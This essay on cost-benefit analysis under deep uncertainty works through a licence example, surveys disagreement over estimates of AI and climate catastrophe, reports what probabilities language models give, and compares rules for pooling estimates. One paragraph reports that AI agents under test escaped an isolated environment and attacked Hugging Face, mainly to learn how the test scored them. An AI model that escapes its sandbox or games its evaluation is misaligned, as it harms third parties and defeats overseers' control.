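# Weighting Deeply Uncertain Catastrophe Estimates in Automated Cost-Benefit Recommendations

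## Cost-benefit recommendations and deep uncertainty

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether to take an action by adding up, in money, what everyone affected stands to gain and lose. If the total is positive, the analysis recommends the action. Governments apply the method to roads, railways, flood defences and regulations. It has been central to US federal rulemaking since 1981, as the Center for Progressive Reform recounts in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) must approve every significant regulation on the basis of its cost-benefit analysis.

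Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities because most actions have more than one possible outcome. Analysts can usually find them for everyday hazards, but often not for rare catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe may be one in a hundred thousand under one model and one in ten under another, with no record of past cases to settle the matter. Analysts face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of the outcomes. The recommendation then depends on how someone combines the conflicting estimates and on the *decision rule*, the procedure that turns the results under every model into one recommendation. Software that issues recommendations also depends on both choices, which it may not show to the user.

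### How the sum works

A town is considering a £40m flood barrier. Engineers estimate that there is a 30% chance of a serious flood during the barrier's life, and that the barrier would then prevent £200m of damage. The expected benefit is 30% of £200m, or £60m. Subtracting the cost leaves an expected net benefit of £20m, so the recommendation is to build. The town will end up either £160m better off if the flood comes or £40m worse off if it does not, and £20m is the average of those two results weighted by their probabilities.

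A full appraisal has more steps but the same shape. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual that British officials follow when they appraise public spending and regulation, starts from a shortlist of options that always includes "business as usual", the outcome if nothing changes. Officials put the costs and benefits of each option into pounds where they can and strip out inflation. They then discount later years, because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later. The standard rate is 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, at which £1,000 of benefit in year 5 counts as £842 today. Benefits minus costs gives the net present social value. Where an item could take several values, officials may multiply each value by its probability and add the results, which gives the *expected value*. In symbols, if outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and leaves society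 better or worse off by *v*ᵢ compared with doing nothing, then

expected net benefit = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

with the probabilities summing to one. In the plain version of the method the sign of this number is the verdict: do it if the sum is positive, refuse if it is negative.

HM Treasury ruled out using benefit-cost ratios as a "crude pass/fail test" when it announced the latest revision of the Green Book, the UK government's appraisal manual, in *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*. The manual allows that a proposal may still be worth having if its measured benefits fall short of its costs, for instance because it has a benefit that nobody can put a price on. Still, whether measured benefits exceed costs is the result that a program can most easily compute and print.

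A cost-benefit total can leave out an unlikely catastrophe. Under the British guidance, the simplest way to treat an uncertain item is to give its most likely value, called the central estimate, and a range around it. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the most likely loss is zero, and so is the loss at the 90th percentile. The guidance warns that confidence intervals and 90th-percentile figures often fail to capture such "tail risks", and officials are supposed to consider these risks proportionately. The time horizon can also exclude a catastrophe. The standard period for a regulation is ten years, so a disaster in year forty is not counted unless officials agree a longer period with the Treasury. To include the loss in the total, someone has to list the catastrophe as a separate outcome and give it a probability.

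### What makes a recommendation automated

In an automated recommendation, software selects the inputs, builds the model that links the action to its consequences, and states the verdict. A spreadsheet that multiplies an analyst's numbers automates very little, because the analyst has already made the important choices. The software that makes a recommendation may be a purpose-built program or a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. For example, a user might ask a language model whether a regulator should license a new technology. The system lists the options, retrieves or generates figures for the benefit and the possible damage, assigns a probability to the damage, does the arithmetic, and replies in a paragraph. Existing tools automate different parts of this process.

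Suppose that such a program has a single field for the probability of catastrophe, and that its search finds five estimates. The program must reduce these to one number before it can calculate anything, and it might use the average, the most recent estimate, or the one from the most familiar source. The user then reads that the expected net benefit is +$9bn and cannot tell from that figure that another way of filling the field would have made it negative.

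The UK government expects an official appraising the same licence to provide at least a sensitivity analysis of the preferred option, which shows how the result changes when the assumptions change, and *switching values*, the values at which a key assumption would make the option no longer worth the money. Both go into the advice to the minister. A program reports them only if its designers built them in or its user knows to ask for them.

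### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The flood engineers probably got their 30% from decades of river levels. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) based a theory of profit on the difference between this kind of probability, which he called "risk", and what he called "uncertainty". He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique.

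The distinction affects whether expected value is a good guide. Knight pointed out that a business that knows its probabilities can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. A regulator who licenses hundreds of minor products a year is in much the same position, so following the expected value will give about the right result over all those decisions. But a regulator deciding on a single technology that might cause an enormous disaster has no series of decisions to average over and no past cases from which to estimate the probability.

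Knight thought people could still make decisions when the odds can't be measured, and that in practice they would sometimes decide just as they would with measurable odds. He observed that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and then "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. Considered alone, the case calls for the same conduct whether or not the odds are measurable. People who see no need for a separate theory of deep uncertainty still make roughly this argument, since a regulator has to say yes or no and either answer amounts to a bet at some odds. But Knight also thought that a person's attitude to a single case should depend on the size of the stakes and how often comparable stakes are likely to recur, as well as on the mathematical probability. His example was a decision that puts someone's whole fortune or life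 at stake. A possible catastrophe is similar, and much of the later disagreement about decision rules is about how much weight to give his exception.

Economists now use the word *ambiguity* for not knowing which probability distribution is the true one. For example, an urn might hold 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or black in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is one in three, so a bet on red involves only risk in Knight's sense. A bet on yellow involves ambiguity because the chance of drawing yellow could be anything from zero to two in three. The player still knows everything else about the urn's contents, including that there are no green balls.

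Deep uncertainty takes away some of that comfort. The usual modern definition comes from work on *robust decision making*, a family of methods developed largely at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, for finding actions that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, applied the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

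- the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to each other
- the probability distributions for the variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

The words "cannot agree on" make the definition wider than Knight's. If two experts are each quite sure of different probabilities, the official who has to act on their advice is still in deep uncertainty. The definition also allows for the possibility that nobody has written down the true model. Lempert and colleagues stressed that the long-term future may depend mostly on factors very different from today's and hard to imagine from today's experience.

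Official practice has not caught up with this. The Center for Progressive Reform says American cost-benefit analysis has a major blind spot because its techniques suit harms whose probability analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence, and it describes the 2003 White House guidance on the remaining cases as vague. It proposes that an agency unable to quantify the likelihood of a harm should say so openly, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, summarise the credible evidence and, at a minimum, describe alternative scenarios. It also concedes that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes. The White House budget office replaced the 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, in 2023, but rescinded the new version and reinstated the old one in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). Some decisions also now receive less outside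 scrutiny. A memo of October 2025 cut OIRA's review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules deemed "factually unlawful". According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), this leaves the office practically no time to weigh in.

### Uncertainty inside a model and uncertainty between models

The definition used by Lempert and colleagues lists models separately from the probabilities inside them, and the difference affects the arithmetic. Suppose a plant has two safety systems, either of which is enough to prevent a disaster. Tests suggest that each system fails about 1% of the time when needed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, but the uncertainty in the test results means it could be anywhere from 0.0025% to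 0.04%. This is called *parameter uncertainty* because the structure of the model is fixed and only one of its numbers is in doubt.

Now suppose that a single event, such as a power cut, would knock out both systems, so that whenever one fails the other fails too. The chance of disaster is then about 1%, a hundred times higher, even though the test results are the same. Not knowing which of these cases applies is *model uncertainty*. Further testing of each system on its own would narrow the 0.5% to 2% range, but it would not show whether the failures are linked.

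Plain expected-value analysis handles parameter uncertainty easily if the analysts agree on how likely each value of the parameter is. When the loss is a fixed sum, the expected net benefit is linear in the probability of disaster, so only the average of that probability matters. An analyst who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% gets the same answer as one who is sure that it is 1%. The same averaging works across models if analysts can assign each model a share of belief, known as its *model weight*. Under deep uncertainty, those weights are missing or in dispute.

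### The licence example

A regulator is deciding whether to license a new technology. Refusing the licence yields zero. Granting it brings a certain benefit of $10bn, but the technology might cause a catastrophe costing $1,000bn. Both sums are present values; at the British discount rate of 3.5%, a catastrophe thirty years away would have to cost about $2,800bn in real terms when it happened to count as $1,000bn now. Only the probability of catastrophe is in dispute. The regulator has five models of it, which form the *model set*, the collection of models that the analysis admits as possible.

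Under any one model, the expected net benefit of licensing, in billions of dollars, is 10 − 1,000*p*, where *p* is that model's probability of catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss ($bn) | Expected net benefit of licensing ($bn) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | +9.99 | license |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | +9.9 | license |
| 0.1% | 1 | +9 | license |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | indifferent |
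| 10% | 100 | −90 | refuse |

The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which the expected net benefit is zero. Setting 10 − 1,000*p* to zero gives *p* = 10/1,000, or 1%. Plain expected-value analysis recommends granting the licence if the probability is below 1% and refusing it if the probability is higher. The break-even probability is a switching value in the British sense, applied to the probability. It is convenient because the analyst can calculate it from the benefit and the size of the loss, without estimating how likely the catastrophe is. The result does depend on how the analyst defines the benefit and the loss. If the catastrophe would also wipe out the $10bn benefit, for example, the break-even probability falls slightly, to 10/1,010, or 0.99%.

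Each probability in the table is ten times the one before, but the net benefits are not evenly spaced. Moving from 0.001% to 0.1% lowers the expected net benefit by less than $1bn, while moving from 1% to 10% lowers it by $90bn. Disagreement over the three lowest estimates therefore has almost no practical importance here, and the recommendation depends mainly on how seriously to take the 10% model. The zero in the fourth row is also somewhat suspect, because it represents a 99% chance of gaining $10bn and a 1% chance of losing $990bn, and many people who accept the arithmetic would still not feel indifferent about taking that gamble.

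The licence passes under three of the five models, fails under one and breaks even under the other. The regulator could combine the five probabilities into a single figure and compare it with the break-even probability of 1%, but their mean is above 1% and their median is below it, so the recommendation depends on how she combines them. She could instead apply a decision rule directly to the five net benefits, but she would then have to defend the rule. Either way, she would want to know whether her choice could cause a *sign reversal*, in which the recommendation switches between "do it" and "do not" while the underlying data stay the same. A reversal is not always possible. If the catastrophe cost $50bn, for example, the break-even probability would be 20%, the licence would pass under all five models, and no average of their estimates could lead to a refusal.

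## How far estimates of catastrophe disagree, and why

The five probabilities in the licence example run from 0.001% to 10%, a ten-thousandfold range. Published estimates of catastrophe can differ just as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, believes it is effectively zero. Two outspoken individuals are a poor guide to a field, so it helps to start with surveys that asked many people the same question.

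### Estimates for artificial intelligence

One large survey of AI researchers has run in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. The organisers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Some of these researchers, who publish at the same conferences, see no risk, while others think the outcome more likely than not.

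The organisers also tried two other wordings. When they limited the question to the next 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI systems, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. These higher figures are odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to picture. The doubling of the median is still small next to the differences between individual researchers.

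Researchers answered the newest wave of the survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median on the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth replied. The organisers suspect that the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals used to find names. Which way this biases the result is unclear.

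Another approach is to compare subject experts with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well, did this in an existential-risk tournament and published its report in 2023. Kauk describes the gap between the two groups as roughly an order of magnitude. A gap that large can reverse a recommendation if the break-even probability falls inside it. In the licence example, a probability of 0.3% gives an expected net benefit of +$7bn, while 3% gives −$20bn. It is hard to decide which group to believe, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, while the experts know the subject but mostly have no forecasting record.

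The institute now asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical forecasts and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also covers much nearer events. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Scores on such questions should eventually show who judges the pace of AI well. They will be weaker evidence of who judges extinction risk well, since someone could forecast working hours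 accurately and still be wrong about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Estimates for climate change

Climate scientists have far more data than AI forecasters, but an estimate of climate damage still depends on several uncertain steps. One is estimating *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. A *damage function* then converts each level of warming into lost economic output.

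Modest disagreements at each step can produce a large one at the end. For example, two invented damage functions might both put the loss at 1% of output for 2°C of warming, but one grows with the square of the temperature and the other with its fourth power. At 5°C, the first gives a loss of about 6% and the second about 39%. An analyst who accepts both functions and the IPCC's range of 2°C to 5°C for climate sensitivity therefore gets losses from 1% to 39% for the same doubling of carbon dioxide. Observations do little to narrow this range because the world has not yet warmed enough for the two functions to differ much.

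The real damage functions disagree for reasons beyond their exponents. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) points out that the IPCC could not identify a robust range of global estimates because the estimates varied so much and their methods were so hard to compare. Farber, a legal scholar, allows that economists might find this judgment too harsh, but concludes that nobody can assume present estimates give the true distribution of damages.

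The effects of warming on ice sheets are even harder to estimate. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for the possible collapse of West Antarctic ice sheets and ice shelves, and for global sea level rise, when warming exceeds 3°C. Since 3°C is also the panel's best estimate of climate sensitivity, this uncertainty applies to much of the ordinary range of outcomes as well as to the extreme end. The panel also thinks sea level could rise by tens of metres over thousands of years at higher levels of warming.

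### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement would exist however carefully people asked their questions, because there are no past cases to count. Medicines regulators are in a much better position. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and trials produce enough cases for statistical analysis. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to argue that advanced AI poses a problem beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which a decision-maker can list the possible events but doesn't know their probabilities. They argue that with advanced AI, nobody can complete the list.

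Smaller incidents provide some evidence about catastrophe, but only when combined with a theory of how they might escalate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. People who expect more capable systems to behave the same way will raise their estimate of catastrophe, while those who attribute the incident to a badly secured test, which engineers can fix, may barely change theirs.

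Experts also disagree because they have different causal models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that these models persist because many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. That might be a reason to give their low estimates less weight. But people who study a danger full time have usually chosen to do so because they already thought it serious, so their high estimates are subject to selection bias. Interviews with company insiders have the same problem. According to SMARTmania, Palisade Research, a non-profit that published twelve such interviews in 2026, concedes that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

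Other differences are less deep and arise because people are answering different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100bn of losses, which is far short of extinction. A program that searched for "probability of AI catastrophe", found this figure and multiplied it by the $1,000bn loss in the licence example would be combining the probability of one event with the loss from another.

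| Who answered | Event | Time limit | Assumed policy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None stated | Median 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 (same survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None stated | Median 5% |
| 272 AI experts, 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100bn lost | 5 years | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

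Forecasts can differ for unclear reasons even when the questions are carefully defined. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. The median date for an even chance of fully automating every occupation was 2098. The two milestones sound almost the same, and the organisers are unsure why the answers are 56 years apart.

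Differences in the period covered can hide a disagreement between estimates as well as create one. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, with no period attached. Insider.gr reports that the head of a safety team at Anthropic gives more than 10% for the next decade. These similar figures could imply very different annual risks. If the risk is equal in every year, 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year, ten times the roughly 0.105% a year implied by 10% over a century. A regulator considering a five-year licence therefore needs to know what period an estimate covers.

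People also make different assumptions about policy, often without stating them. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, sets this beside an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose quoted statement has no time limit. For a public event at Harvard, the organisers adapted the question from the 2023 survey, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The added word is one possible reason for the difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also lists a self-selected audience, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than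 two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Climate scientists publish separate results for each emissions scenario. Farber quotes IPCC projections that warming by the end of the 23rd century will likely be 2.3°C to 4.6°C under a middle scenario and 6.6°C to 14.1°C under a very high one. The two ranges don't overlap, so a single figure that merged them would mostly reflect a guess about future policy.

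The assumed policy matters even more in a cost-benefit analysis, because the regulator's decision is itself a policy. She needs to compare the probability of catastrophe if she grants the licence with the probability if she refuses it. The licence example assumes that the probability is zero if she refuses. Suppose instead that other developers create a 9.9% risk whatever she decides, and that the licence raises it to 10%. Only the extra 0.1 percentage points count against the licence, and the expected net benefit is +$9bn. If she attributed the whole 10% to the licence, she would get −$90bn and refuse. None of the surveys above included a question about this difference in probability.

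### When the argument behind a small estimate is wrong

Farber argues that when two models of the same situation have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the situation well, and both models may be wrong. This is a particular problem for very small probabilities, because an estimate of one in a hundred thousand usually comes from an argument, and arguments of that kind contain mistakes much more often than that.

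Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable*, with the safety of particle colliders as their main case. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the only number that the argument itself supplies. The analyst has to judge how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it is not.

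The most optimistic model in the licence example gives a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 10%, the figure from the most pessimistic model. The total is 0.001% × 99% + 10% × 1%, or about 0.101%. This is about a hundred times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the reasoning is flawed. The recommendation stays the same, because the expected net benefit only drops from +$9.99bn to about +$8.99bn. The chance of a flaw would have to be roughly 10% for the total to reach the 1% break-even probability.

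Doubt has a much smaller effect on large estimates. Suppose the most pessimistic model gives a 10% probability of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the true probability would be 0.1%. The estimate then falls only to 9.01%. The possibility of error is therefore a general reason to distrust tiny probabilities more than large ones.

Using the formula means estimating two unknown numbers instead of one, and P(*X* | not *A*) is hard to estimate. Leaving out the second term to avoid this amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the technology dangerous, so a low value for P(*X* | not *A*) is justified if the error leaves the conclusion intact or there is separate evidence of safety. The formula also helps the regulator decide where to focus her effort. Once an estimate is down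 to 0.001%, further refinements inside the model are almost useless compared with an independent check of its structure.

### What language models answer

A program that writes its own cost-benefit analysis may get its probability from a language model, so it matters what probabilities these models give. Kauk, at the University of Jena, put the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each had to return a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk used every level of reasoning effort that each model offers, meaning how much working it generates before it answers, and repeated every query five times. The 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total.

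At their default settings, the models gave a median estimate of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The median is close to people's estimates and happens to equal the researchers' median in the December 2024 wave. But the models varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the 1,321 researchers. Kauk averaged each model's five answers before comparing, which removes some random variation. His reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation about a quarter larger, so the averaging explains very little of the gap.

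More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate but widened the interval. Compared with medium effort, the upper end was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

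Kauk warns against reading this as 241 opinions in favour of 10%, because the answers are not independent. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the survey question and its published results, and 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also adjust how their models respond. By a standard formula, if the errors of *n* estimates all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, that is about two independent estimates.

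Price is a rough indicator of capability, so to explain the price effect Kauk considers whether more capable models have some knowledge of what they can do, which would make their estimates more reliable. He says his data do not show this. Price might also correlate with different training data or a different style of answering, and he used only one prompt, in English. For now, the results are better evidence of what the models absorbed in training than of the risk itself. The narrow spread of estimates is a particular problem for software that treats agreement among models as a sign that the true probability is well known.

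### Human and simulated experts on cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) studied a more concrete question than Kauk's, about cybercrime, though neither question has a known right answer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they built models of nine kinds of attack, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from simulated experts, which they made by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas.

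The experts estimated how each factor would change if criminals had AI of a given ability. The researchers defined ability by the hardest task the AI could complete on a standard cybersecurity test. For each ability level, the human experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to every estimate and sampled repeatedly from all of them to get a distribution of the total annual loss.

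The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Errors in the same direction multiply through a model like this, so in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

The two groups also differed in how they treated extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions to the same centre and middle width, so that only their shapes differed. The human experts' distributions grew heavier tails as the assumed AI became more capable, with more of the probability in very large losses. This makes sense because the most capable level described systems that nobody had yet observed. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for AI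 at its then-current level. An analyst who relied on the simulated experts would have calculated a lower expected loss and missed a warning that the estimates become less reliable further from experience.

This evidence is thin because only nine of the 43 people invited accepted, they worked on a single scenario, and the tail estimates can't be checked against an outcome. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. The personas may also have been too similar to produce much disagreement. Murray and colleagues call their results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. However, Kauk found a similarly narrow range with a different question and many more models, so the narrowness is less likely to be specific to one set of personas.

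### From scenarios to expected losses

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure, which they call dark speculation, for risks that have no past cases and perhaps not even a list of possible events. A team first writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then use the story to estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency multiplies the two numbers, adds the result to its running total for that category of risk, publishes it, and commissions the next story.

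The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set a precedent when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. No such attack has ever happened, but with that much detail an insurer can work out which of its policies would pay out.

The arithmetic comes from a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If underwriters expect a $1,000bn catastrophe once in 500 years, the expected loss is $2bn a year. Before discounting, a licence worth $10bn would break even against that risk after five years. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't speculate and picks up only a fraction π of the imagined risk by chance. That analyst's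 estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, or $1.5bn a year if π is a quarter.

The comparison assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for imagined events can't be checked against real outcomes. Their model includes the underwriters' errors but assumes they average out to zero, so the errors make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. But underwriters who have all just read the same frightening story could easily err in the same direction. The proposed method keeps the storytellers and the underwriters independent of each other to try to limit this.

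It is also unclear how much probability to attach to a story. A bomb on a particular corner at eleven in the morning is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in some city, so adding up a few detailed stories will miss most of the risk. If the underwriters instead price the general type of event, they will count the same risk twice when stories overlap. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the agency can add up the categories only if they don't overlap. The total will still leave out events that nobody has thought of, however many rounds there are.

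## Combining several estimates into one probability

The regulator in the licence example has five probabilities of catastrophe, and the formula for expected net benefit has room for one. Statisticians call the step from many estimates to one *pooling*. The simplest method, the *linear pool*, is a weighted average of the probabilities. With estimates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to one,

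linear pool = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

With equal weights this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. The *logarithmic pool* takes the average on a different scale. The analyst first converts each probability to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. She then multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

pooled odds = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ

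and converts the result back with *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*). With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. A third option is the median, the middle estimate when all of them stand in order.

| Method, equal weights | Probability of catastrophe | Expected net benefit of licensing ($bn) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.22% | −12.2 | refuse |
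| Median | 0.1% | +9 | license |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.102% | +8.98 | license |

The arithmetic mean is so much higher because the five probabilities add up to 11.11%, and 10 points of that come from one model. If the other four estimates were all exactly zero, the mean would still be 2% and the verdict would still be to refuse. Doubling the highest estimate to 20% raises the mean to 4.22%, but raises the logarithmic pool only from 0.102% to 0.120%. The logarithmic pool is more sensitive than the mean to very low estimates. Cutting the lowest estimate from 0.001% to 0.0000001% reduces the pool to 0.016% and leaves the mean at 2.22%.

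Equal weights are only one possible choice. Suppose the regulator gives the 10% model some other weight and divides the rest equally among the other four. Under the linear pool, the verdict changes from "license" to "refuse" once the 10% model has more than about 7.4% of the weight. The threshold is about 59% under the logarithmic pool and 50% under a weighted median. A regulator who averages probabilities therefore has to decide whether the 10% model deserves more than about 7.4% of the weight, and few people could defend such a precise judgment.

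### The case for averaging probabilities

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of the common formulas gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the American one. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance of being true is 55%.

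The five models fit this description if the regulator regards them as competing estimates of the same probability, one of which is right. If she gives each a one in five chance of being right, then by the laws of probability her combined probability must be 2.22%. Linear pooling also preserves expected value, so averaging the five net benefits gives the same −$12.2bn as averaging the probabilities first and calculating the net benefit once.

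Linear pooling has another advantage when a catastrophe has several possible causes. Suppose one expert gives 0.1% to an engineered pandemic and 10% to a loss of control over AI, while another gives the same figures the other way round. If the two causes can't both happen, both experts put the total at 10.1%. Pooling the totals logarithmically gives 10.1%, but pooling each cause logarithmically and adding the results gives only about 2.1%. Linear pooling gives 10.1% in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that linear pooling has this property and logarithmic pooling lacks it. A program that pools each cause logarithmically before adding them could therefore report a total far below the one every expert gave.

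The main worry about linear pooling is that one bad source can decide the outcome. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favour of the linear pool, imagines nine people who say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment. Another commenter responded with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the sequence's length, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right. The regulator would have to know how the 10% model reached its figure.

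### The case for averaging log odds

Supporters of logarithmic pooling think linear pooling discards information from confident experts. Averaging 0.1% with 50% gives about 25%, and replacing the 0.1% with one in a billion would hardly change that. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates that the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%. Someone who says 0.1% presumably has strong evidence that the event won't happen, and logarithmic pooling gives that evidence more influence on the result.

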